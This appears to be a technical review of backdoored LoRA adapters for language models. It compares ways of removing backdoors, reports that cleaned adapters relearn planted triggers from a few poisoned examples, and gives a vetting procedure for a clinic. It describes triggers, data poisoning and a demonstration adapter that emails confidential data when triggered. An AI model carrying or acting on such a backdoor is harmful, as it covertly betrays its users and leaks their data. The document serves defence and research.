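| NEEDLE | The trigger, plus harmful and harmless prompts | Changes the base weights; harmful answers rose by 4 points on Gemma |
| Yang and colleagues' projection | Clean task examples and brief training | Tested on image models only |
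| Truncation | Only the adapter | Perplexity worse than with no adapter |
| Fine-Pruning | Clean examples and a choice of how much to prune | Almost no effect on larger models |
| Safe LoRA | Original and chat versions of the model | Not designed for triggers |
| LoRA-Patch | Base model, harmful and harmless prompts | Backdoors still worked 39% to 71% of the time |

The success rates behind this table come from different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The near-zero results for Fu and Gao's projection come mostly from very small models and from backdoors that produce a fixed text, while LoRA-Patch was tested on backdoors that make larger models comply with many different requests. Nobody has yet tested all these methods on the same set of adapters, with each method run as its designers intended.

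The researchers could also confirm a removal by typing the trigger, but a user usually doesn't know it. The user can repeat the behavioural tests that raised the suspicion, but if those tests never activated the backdoor, their results will look the same whether or not the edit worked.

A user with enough clean examples to guide a removal method could instead train a replacement adapter. This took Fu and Gao about 69 seconds on 100 examples and about nine minutes on 1,000. Projection with harmless phrases makes the most sense for someone with no task data, but that person is also least able to measure how much of the adapter's skill is left.

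## Whether a cleaned adapter stays clean

A cleaned adapter can stop reacting to its trigger and still retain much of what the attacker trained into it. When researchers trained cleaned adapters on five new poisoned examples, most of the backdoors worked again after a single pass. A model that had never had a backdoor learned the same behaviour in two passes, so what remained after cleaning gave an attacker only a small advantage. This matters mainly to people who keep training an adapter on data from outsiders.

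Cleaning can stop the trigger from producing the attacker's behaviour but leave something in the adapter that makes the behaviour easier to relearn. The backdoor has then been suppressed rather than erased. A researcher can check for this by teaching the backdoor to both the cleaned adapter and one that never had it. If a cleaned recipe adapter goes back to recommending Bramblewick jam after five examples and the other adapter needs fifty, the cleaning only suppressed the backdoor.

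### Retraining on clean data

The most obvious way to clean an adapter is to keep training it on clean examples. Dong and colleagues did this with three of their trojaned LLaMA adapters for up to 3,750 further steps, twice the length of their usual training. The planted keyword still appeared in a high share of triggered answers, and the FUSION backdoor weakened least. The researchers had chosen adapters with strong backdoors, so weaker backdoors might fade sooner.

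Huo and colleagues found much the same on newer models. After a short round of clean fine-tuning, the average attack success rate went from 76.8% to 78.4% on Llama 3 8B, from 73.7% to 72.7% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 78.2% to 78.6% on Mistral 7B. The adapters' accuracy on maths problems fell by one to three points. CROW, which uses clean data to make a model's layers behave more consistently, took longer and still left the average at 72% or higher.

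Clean and poisoned gradients are nearly orthogonal, so an adapter can learn a backdoor without losing its skill. For the same reason, later training on clean data does little to remove the backdoor. For example, training on clean recipes that never mention a picnic hardly changes how the adapter responds to prompts that do.

#### When the clean update is too weak

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) studied a related case, where the backdoor is in the base model and the user trains a clean adapter on top. They planted backdoors in BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA, then fine-tuned each model on clean data for three classification tasks. LoRA left the backdoor's success rate between 84% and 100% in all 18 combinations of model, trigger and task. Full fine-tuning brought the rate below 50% in eight of them but failed completely on one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical.

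Earlier researchers mostly blamed LoRA's low rank. Luong and Chen argue instead that the clean update is too weak and points in unhelpful directions. In their simplified model, the update overcomes the backdoor only if the user multiplies it by more than

s* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff) × (σ_pre/σ_Δ)

σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the base weights and the update. ρ_bd is the fraction of the base weights' strength that pushes a triggered input towards the attacker's label, and ρ_eff is the fraction of the update's strength that pushes it towards the correct label. If σ_pre is 10 and ρ_bd is 0.6, the backdoor has a strength of 6. If σ_Δ is 1 and ρ_eff is 0.5, the update's corrective strength is 0.5, so the user would have to multiply the update by more than 12 to outweigh the backdoor.

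When Luong and Chen scaled up a trained LLaMA adapter, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then fell sharply, as the formula predicts. At the largest scale, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell too.

Fu and Gao cite this work as a finding about backdoored adapters, but it only partly applies to adapters. A trojaned adapter's backdoor is in A and B, the same matrices that clean retraining changes, so retraining doesn't have to overcome a backdoor in the much larger base weights. The gradient argument above is probably the better explanation for adapters.

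### Merging in a safety adapter

Merging in a safety adapter hardly helps either. When Liu and colleagues tried it, the backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time. The merge multiplied the trojaned adapter by 0.6 and the safety adapter by 0.4, so it weakened the backdoor's weight changes without removing them.

A user has to weaken an adapter a lot to disable its backdoor. When Fu and Gao weakened the backdoored Spark-X2.6 4B adapter to 70% of its strength, the trigger still worked 92% of the time. Their model and backdoor were different, so this result is only a rough guide. Weakening an adapter much further also removes more of its skill.

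Liu and colleagues suspect that the safety adapter works better against visible problems, such as toxic language, than against hidden ones. Most of the small improvement was on the backdoor that insults the user. The safety adapter's designers never claimed it would stop backdoors.

### Teaching the backdoor again

To test whether cleaning had erased a backdoor, Fu and Gao tried to bring it back, which they call reactivation. They merged each cleaned adapter into Qwen 2.5 0.5B, attached a new rank-8 adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. After each epoch (one pass through the five examples), they measured how often the trigger worked. They gave the same training to the plain base model and to adapters trained only on clean data.

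The table shows results on 12 test prompts. The rows for LoRA-Patch, NEEDLE and two-sided projection use Fu and Gao's own versions of those methods.

| Starting point | Before training | After one epoch | After two epochs | Loss in first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, one direction | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Two-sided projection, from the weights | 0% | 97% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Two-sided projection, from added phrases | 0% | 92% | 100% | 0.48 |
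| Adapted LoRA-Patch | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.24 |
| Adapted NEEDLE | 58% | 100% | 100% | 0.08 |
| Base model, no adapter | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Clean adapter, 100 examples | 0% | 0% | 67% | 2.41 |
| Clean adapter, 1,000 examples | 0% | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |

Truncation, Fine-Pruning and adversarial pruning did no better: the backdoor's success rate was back at 92% to 100% after one epoch. By the third epoch, it worked every time in every model in the table, including those that started with a clean adapter.

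The last column shows the model's loss on the five poisoned answers during the first epoch. The cleaned model's loss of 0.40 corresponds to an average probability of about 67% for each correct token, compared with 10% for the base model's loss of 2.27. Some of that difference reflects learning within the epoch, but it suggests that the cleaned model still assigned fairly high probability to the rest of the planted text once the text had begun, even though the model no longer started it on its own.

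The backdoor also returned in one epoch on the 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen 2.5. With a Chinese sales message as the planted text, the cleaned adapter reached 100% after one epoch while the base model reached 25%, so a clean model doesn't always start from zero.

### Why the backdoor comes back so quickly

Fu and Gao's projection deletes an output direction u from B but leaves A alone. If someone then trains the cleaned adapter further, a simple gradient step changes B by

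−η(α/r)gaᵀ

where η is the step size, a is A's output for the input, and g is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output. A still responds to the trigger, so a is large on poisoned examples. The layer has stopped pushing along u, and pushing that way would lower the error on those examples, so g has a component along u. The first step therefore puts back some of what the projection removed.

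Suppose the projection has deleted the jam direction from the recipe adapter, g is −0.5 along that direction, and η(α/r) is 0.1. If A still outputs 4 for "picnic", one step gives B a strength of 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2 along the jam direction. The next time "picnic" appears, the output moves 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 towards jam. If A outputs only 0.1, as an untrained A might, the same step moves the output by 0.0005.

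Fu and Gao measured this gradient in all 168 matrices of a cleaned adapter. On average, 3.5% of its squared size lay along the deleted direction. They compare this with 0.1% for a random direction, which is correct for a matrix with 896 outputs. Some of the matrices have only 128 outputs, so the average for a random direction should be about 0.3%. The measured share is still more than ten times that.

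#### What remains after folding

This explanation applies to someone who keeps training the cleaned adapter itself. In the reactivation test, however, Fu and Gao had already folded the adapter into the base model, so A no longer existed as a separate matrix. When they kept the poisoned A but set B to zero before folding, the model relearned the backdoor no faster than the clean base did. The cleaned model's head start therefore came from whatever cleaning had left in the product BA.

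They tested this by removing more and more directions from both sides of the adapter. After each round, they measured how strongly a trigger phrase still changed its output, compared with the original adapter.

| Directions removed from each side | Remaining response to trigger phrases | Attack success after one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 75% |
| 4 | 23% | 42% |
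| 5 | 17% | 8% |
| 6 | 12% | 0% |

The figures depend on the setup. In a separate test with 50 prompts and three random seeds, removing one direction from each side left 49% after one epoch instead of 100%. The trend is still clear, and the size of the leftover weights doesn't explain it. When Fu and Gao randomly rotated the poisoned adapter's output directions, which kept its size the same, the head start disappeared. When they added enough random noise to more than double the adapter's size, the backdoor still came back in one epoch.

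After the second epoch, the backdoor's success rate was 100% regardless of how many directions had been removed. Removing every direction leaves only the base model, which also learns the backdoor in two epochs.

### A remedy that replaces most of the adapter

An adapter can resist poisoning for longer than the base model only if it contains something that works against the poison. The clean adapters did, because they had learned to give ordinary answers to similar questions. Their size doesn't explain the resistance, since randomly rotating the output directions of the 1,000-example adapter kept its size the same but raised the attack's second-epoch success rate from 42% to 100%.

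Fu and Gao's remedy therefore adds clean material as well as removing poison. It deletes six of the eight directions from both A and B in a single pass, using the same 84 short prompts as their simpler projection. It then takes the strongest parts of a clean reference adapter, removes anything that overlaps with the output directions of the two original parts it kept, and uses what remains to fill the six empty places.

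On the 12 test prompts, this held attack success to 0% after one epoch and 25% after two. The next table gives the results from the larger test with 50 prompts and three seeds.

| Starting point | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Six directions removed, nothing added | 0% | 100% |
| Full remedy, 1,000-example reference | 1.3% | 43.3% |
| Clean adapter, 1,000 examples | 0% | 42.0% |
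| Full remedy, 100-example reference | 5.3% | 81.3% |
| Clean adapter, 100 examples | 6.7% | 76.0% |

The remedy did about as well as a clean adapter trained on the same number of examples, which is unsurprising because the repaired adapter consists mostly of the reference. Judging by the sizes Fu and Gao report, the part kept from the original accounts for less than 2% of the repaired adapter's squared size. Perplexity on ordinary answers fell to 6.5, close to that of an adapter trained on the 1,000 clean examples, but this is weak evidence that the downloaded adapter's own skill survived. A user who already has a good reference adapter could load that instead.

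How long the remedy lasted also depended on the kind of trigger. After one epoch, the backdoor's success rate was still 0% for every kind tested. After two, it was 50% for a business phrase or a clause inside the prompt, and 100% for a sentence structure or a pair of clauses. On InternLM 2.5 1.8B, removing six directions without adding a reference didn't delay the backdoor, whose success rate returned to 100% in the first epoch.

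### Who needs to worry about reactivation

Each of the five examples pairs a trigger with the planted answer, so they have to come from someone who wants to restore the backdoor. A hobbyist who cleans an adapter and runs it without further training never supplies them. That user mainly needs to know whether the cleaning stopped the trigger, and the reactivation result doesn't change whether it did.

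In this experiment, an attacker who can choose the training data also gains little from what remains of the trojan after cleaning. The same five examples backdoored a clean base model in two epochs and a clean adapter in three. A company that trains repeatedly on an attacker's examples therefore risks a backdoor even if its adapter was never trojaned.

But Fu and Gao trained on poisoned examples alone, and an attacker would more often have to hide a few among many clean ones. A model that was never poisoned may learn nothing from so few. For example, adding ten poisoned examples to 546 clean ones had no measurable effect on Lelle's injection filter. If a cleaned adapter relearned its backdoor from five examples in such a mixture, its earlier poisoning could determine whether the attack worked. That experiment has yet to be done, and it would be a better test of the practical danger than the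 existing one.

The finding therefore matters most to a company that cleans an adapter and then keeps training it on customer conversations, web pages or user corrections. An attacker could publish a trojaned adapter and later add a few poisoned examples to that data to restore the trojan. The company can avoid giving the attacker this head start by training a new adapter on the base model, but it still has to check the data for poisoned examples.

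Further training on purely clean data is a smaller concern, because without the planted text, nothing pushes the adapter back towards the deleted direction in particular. Fu and Gao didn't test this case, however, so a company that continues training should repeat its behavioural tests afterwards, including the trigger if it knows it.

A hub that offers cleaned adapters for download can't know what other people will train them on, so it should describe each one as a repaired copy of a trojaned adapter. Anyone planning further training can then start from something else.

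## Deciding whether to load an adapter, step by step

A clinic that wants a medical adapter from an unknown publisher will usually do better to train its own, because no current test can rule out a narrow trigger and restricting what the software can do won't stop bad medical advice. A hobbyist chatting at home can reasonably accept the same adapter after a few minutes of checks, but someone running an agent with access to files and email should normally refuse it.

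Suppose the clinic runs an open chat model with 8 billion weights on its own server. Staff ask it roughly 200 routine questions a day, such as how long to wait between two vaccines. The answers are often vague, and a doctor finds an adapter on a hub. Its publisher claims in the model card that it gives better answers. The publisher's account has no real name and only one upload.

The clinic can work through the steps below in rough order of cost, and stop as soon as one gives it a reason to.

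| Step | Stop if | Go on if |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The base model is good enough, or the clinic can train its own adapter | A measured gap remains that nothing safer closes |
| Source | The model card is false, or the file is an altered copy of another adapter | The description holds up as far as anyone can check |
| File and configuration | The weights come only as pickle, the base model is wrong, or the file holds unexplained extra layers | The format, base model and target modules are as expected |
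| Weights | A detector calibrated for this base model and rank raises an alarm | It raises none, or no such detector exists |
| Behaviour | The adapter adds little, or changes answers in ways its skill doesn't explain | The gain is clear and every change makes sense |
| Cleaning | The clinic can replace the suspect adapter | The skill is irreplaceable and the cleaned adapter passes the tests again |
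| Containment | A planted answer could reach a patient unchecked | Someone checks each answer against an independent source |
| Monitoring | An unexplained answer appears | Regular samples look normal and the setup hasn't changed |

### Need and source

The clinic starts by writing 100 typical questions with answers that a doctor has approved, and tests the base model alone on them. It wants at least 90 correct answers. If the model gets 93 right, an adapter has little to add. Suppose instead that it gets 80, and adding the relevant page of the clinic's treatment guidelines to each prompt raises this to 86. That is still below 90, so the clinic considers an adapter.

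People often skip this step and rely on the score in the model card. But many shared adapters improve performance by only a few per cent or not at all, and the clinic can't identify a useless one without a score for the base model. A score of 86 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so an adapter score of 88 wouldn't have been good evidence of a real benefit.

Next, the clinic searches the hub for an older adapter with the same description. If it finds one with a different hash, it should consider using the original instead. If the publisher is anonymous, no one is accountable for the file, so the later steps matter more. Anonymity doesn't prove bad intent, since most adapters come from individuals.

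### The file, the configuration and the weights

Checking the file format, base model and target modules takes a few minutes. The hub's "ok" badge covers only malware, not the adapter's behaviour.

The clinic should also keep its own copy of the file. SC Media, a security news outlet, describes how someone could take over an adapter's repository and replace the file with a malicious one. Red Hat recommends storing adapters in a private registry and loading them by hash. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, recommends a registry of versions that the organisation has tested and approved. It warns that a hash shows only that a file matches the published one, so it can't reveal anything the publisher did before publishing it.

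The clinic probably can't learn much from the weights, because the published detectors need clean and trojaned adapters for the same base model, and often for the same rank. A threshold taken from a paper can be useless, as Lelle found when the rank changed.

An organisation that can calibrate a detector should use it alongside behavioural tests. On the smaller Qwen model, when no probe resembled the trigger, Lelle's weight check caught every trojaned adapter that probing missed. The clinic has no such detector, so it moves on without counting this step in the adapter's favour.

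### Behaviour

The clinic takes 1,000 questions from its own logs, removes the patients' details and runs each question with the adapter on and off. A doctor reads both answers, because an answer that swaps one common treatment for another might not contain any unusual words. The clinic also tries questions about competing medicines, particular groups of patients and named pharmacies, because an attacker might gain from changing those answers.

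The clinic's own questions are a better test than a public benchmark if the attacker chose a trigger that comes up in ordinary work. Red Hat's trojaned adapter, which reproduces earlier work by originsec, reacts to confidential drug data by emailing it to an outside address. A drug company testing it with realistic lab notes would probably trigger it at once, while general chemistry questions might never trigger it. In Red Hat's short demonstration, which used two prompts with the trigger and two ordinary ones, the adapter leaked data only on the two with the trigger.

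The replies looked normal, so the tester also needs to record every tool call if the model has tools. Red Hat suggests including prompts that shouldn't lead to a tool call, prompts with confidential-looking content, and canaries, which are fake secrets planted to reveal a leak.

Suppose the adapter raises the clinic's score from 86 to 92 and the doctor finds nothing odd. Even after a clean result on 1,000 questions, the trigger rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At 200 questions a day, that means up to three bad answers in a five-day week.

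### Cleaning, containment and monitoring

The clinic has found nothing suspicious, and it shouldn't clean the adapter as a precaution, because projection can remove a harmless adapter's skill. If it had found a suspicious answer, it should have discarded the adapter. Discarding it is also consistent with the current OWASP list. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by a security-training company, an organisation with a poisoned model has to recheck its data, retrain the model or replace it.

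To contain the adapter, the clinic gives the model no tools or internet access. Software compares each drug name and dose with the clinic's own list, and a doctor reads every answer before acting on it. A busy doctor might still accept a real drug that was wrong for the patient. If the clinic planned to let patients use the model without a doctor, it should not load the adapter.

Even after these checks, an unvetted adapter can be loaded through the server. vLLM, for example, can accept new adapters over the network while running. This feature is off by default and intended only for local development, according to a warning in the code, but Red Hat notes that companies sometimes copy the setting from a test system into live use. Anyone who can reach the server could then load an adapter, use it and remove it. The clinic should leave the feature off and load only its approved adapter when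 the server starts.

Once the adapter is in use, the clinic logs each answer with the adapter's hash and reruns a sample of questions every week with the adapter off. If an unexplained answer appears, the clinic switches the adapter off and keeps the file and logs as evidence. The most likely mistake is that, months later, someone connects the model to the appointment system and nobody repeats the tests. The clinic should repeat the behaviour step whenever it adds a tool or a second adapter, or changes the version of the base model.

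With these results, the clinic could use the adapter to draft answers for doctors, but not to advise patients directly.

### Training an adapter instead

Vetting the adapter takes a doctor about as long as writing the training examples to replace it. Reading the 1,000 pairs of answers at 30 seconds a pair takes more than eight hours, and so does writing 100 examples at five minutes each. Liu, Je and colleagues found that a hundred examples can be enough to match most shared adapters. The clinic can start with 100, test the result on its separate set of approved questions, and write more if the score is too low.

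Most of the expense is the doctor's time, because the computing costs little. Red Hat's training run, on 270 short examples, took six and a half minutes for a model with half a billion weights. The clinic's model is 16 times as large, so the same training might take just under two hours on a card with enough memory. If renting the card cost $2 an hour, the bill would be less than $4.

The clinic still has to test its own adapter with harmful requests, because even harmless training examples can weaken a chat model's refusals, as Li and colleagues confirmed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can sometimes extract training data from a finished model, so the examples should also describe invented patients.

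#### When the training data is public

A clinic that can't spare the doctor's time might download a public set of medical questions, but someone may have poisoned that data too. OWASP's 2025 supply-chain entry describes a scenario in which someone alters a public dataset to create a backdoor that favours certain companies.

Suppose a set of 10,000 examples contains 25 poisoned ones, the number that gave Lelle's filter a fully reliable backdoor. A doctor who reads 100 examples at random has a 78% chance of seeing no poisoned ones. The 25 might not be enough in such a large set, but an attacker could add more and still have a good chance of escaping a spot check.

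The Australian guidance suggests training several models on different data and comparing them, though it warns that this may take too many resources for low-risk uses. With LoRA, the extra training takes little compute. The clinic could train one adapter on its own 100 examples and another on the public set, then look for products or treatments that appear only in the second one's answers. Like any behavioural test, this comparison can reveal a backdoor only if one of the test questions triggers it.

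### A hobbyist, a company and an agent

A hobbyist who chats with a model on a home computer can stop much earlier. They should insist on safetensors, check the base model, save the file and try a few dozen prompts with the adapter on and off. If the adapter has a backdoor, it will usually produce a strange or biased answer, which the hobbyist can ignore. They need to be more careful if they plan to act on the model's medical or financial advice.

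Users of a public service may know the trigger, and a clean test result does not protect against them. An adapter from an unknown publisher is therefore a poor choice for a public chatbot, and a worse one for a filter meant to keep attackers out.

The company could instead buy an adapter from a supplier that accepts security terms in a contract, including a duty to report incidents, as the Australian guidance recommends. This gives the company someone to hold responsible, but the adapter could still be trojaned. OWASP describes a case of an attacker infiltrating a supplier and tampering with the adapter during production.

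If the adapter will run in an agent, the company should refuse it unless limits outside the model make the worst possible action tolerable. HackerDNA describes a check that the 2026 OWASP list takes from Simon Willison. An agent is in danger when it can do all three of the following: read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the most serious attacks.

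That advice is about prompt injection, where the attacker's instructions arrive in the content. A trojaned adapter already has the attacker's behaviour in its weights, so removing untrusted content may not help. Red Hat's adapter, for example, reacts to a lab's own notes. The company running the agent therefore has to cut off either the private data or the outside communication. It also has to limit what the agent can change, since an agent can delete a project without sending anything out.

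### What official and professional guidance asks for

Current guidance does recognise hidden triggers, but most of its specific instructions are about files, suppliers and records.

OWASP's 2025 supply-chain entry recommends using trusted suppliers, checking signatures and hashes, and keeping a signed inventory of components. It also warns that an attacker can train a model to score well on safety benchmarks and still give it narrow triggers, and it recommends testing a model as an attacker would, especially on the tasks the organisation plans to use it for.

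OWASP replaced this list in August 2026. The supply chain entry moved from third to fourth and still covers LoRA adapters. According to HackerDNA, the next entry, on poisoning, covers backdoors that stay dormant until a trigger appears, so behavioural testing alone is weak assurance. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more access or freedom than its job needs, rose from sixth to third. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the list's advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks.

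OWASP used incident records in its ranking for the first time. They counted for a quarter of the weight, and a vote by practitioners counted for three quarters. The records came from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of the 7,714 incidents had enough detail to classify. The ranking is weak evidence of how common trojaned adapters are, since users are unlikely to report them.

The Australian guidance, last updated in March 2026, describes the problem most directly. It defines backdoor poisoning as a hidden trigger in a model that otherwise behaves normally, and recommends testing the model's performance before and during use and monitoring its inputs and outputs. But an ordinary performance test can easily miss a backdoor, and the guidance doesn't specify how many prompts to use or which differences count as a failure.

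NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines common terms for attacks on AI, including data poisoning, and the Australian guidance links its list of risks to those terms. NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, a guide to managing AI security risks, which was open for comment until 30 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's summary, organisations following the draft would keep inventories of models and data, check where training data came from, and monitor suppliers continuously. These measures would help a clinic trace a bad adapter after an incident, but not determine whether an adapter has a trigger.

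MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry called "AI Supply Chain Compromise". According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, it covers tampering with hardware, data, software or the model itself. A security team can use this entry to record the threat of a trojaned adapter. Cunningham (2026) reports that MITRE has added new techniques, countermeasures and case studies to the catalogue. Like the NIST vocabulary, the catalogue is more useful to a team describing the danger than to a user judging a particular file.

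### What a hub could do that a user cannot

A hub could calibrate the weight detectors that the clinic couldn't use, because it already has hundreds of adapters at the common ranks for each popular base model. It could train trojaned ones for comparison and measure how often a detector flags ordinary uploads. Undiscovered trojans among those uploads would hardly affect the result if they were rare. The hub could then scan every new adapter and run the slower behavioural tests only on those that look suspicious.

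The hub could also compare uploads with each other. A clinic that downloads one file may not know that most of it comes from someone else's adapter. If the hub stored a hash for each weight matrix as well as for the whole file, it could spot an upload that copies another adapter's attention matrices and adds new feed-forward ones, as a feed-forward merge does. Small changes to the copied weights would defeat exact matching, so the hub would also need to look for close matches. Many of these uploads would be honest merges, so the hub could link to the original and let users compare the two.

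Reports from different users are also more useful together. One clinic might dismiss a strange drug recommendation as an ordinary error, but five similar reports about the same file would justify an investigation. The hub could then suspend the adapter, warn the accounts that had downloaded it and search for other uploads with similar weights. It could also survey a random sample of adapters to estimate how common trojaned ones are.

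The hub can't test the adapter as the clinic will use it, because it doesn't have the clinic's questions, standing instructions, tools or other adapters. It could publish the hash of the file it tested, the base model, the test prompts and its detector's false alarm rate. The clinic could then confirm that it has the same file and spend its own time testing the adapter on medical questions.
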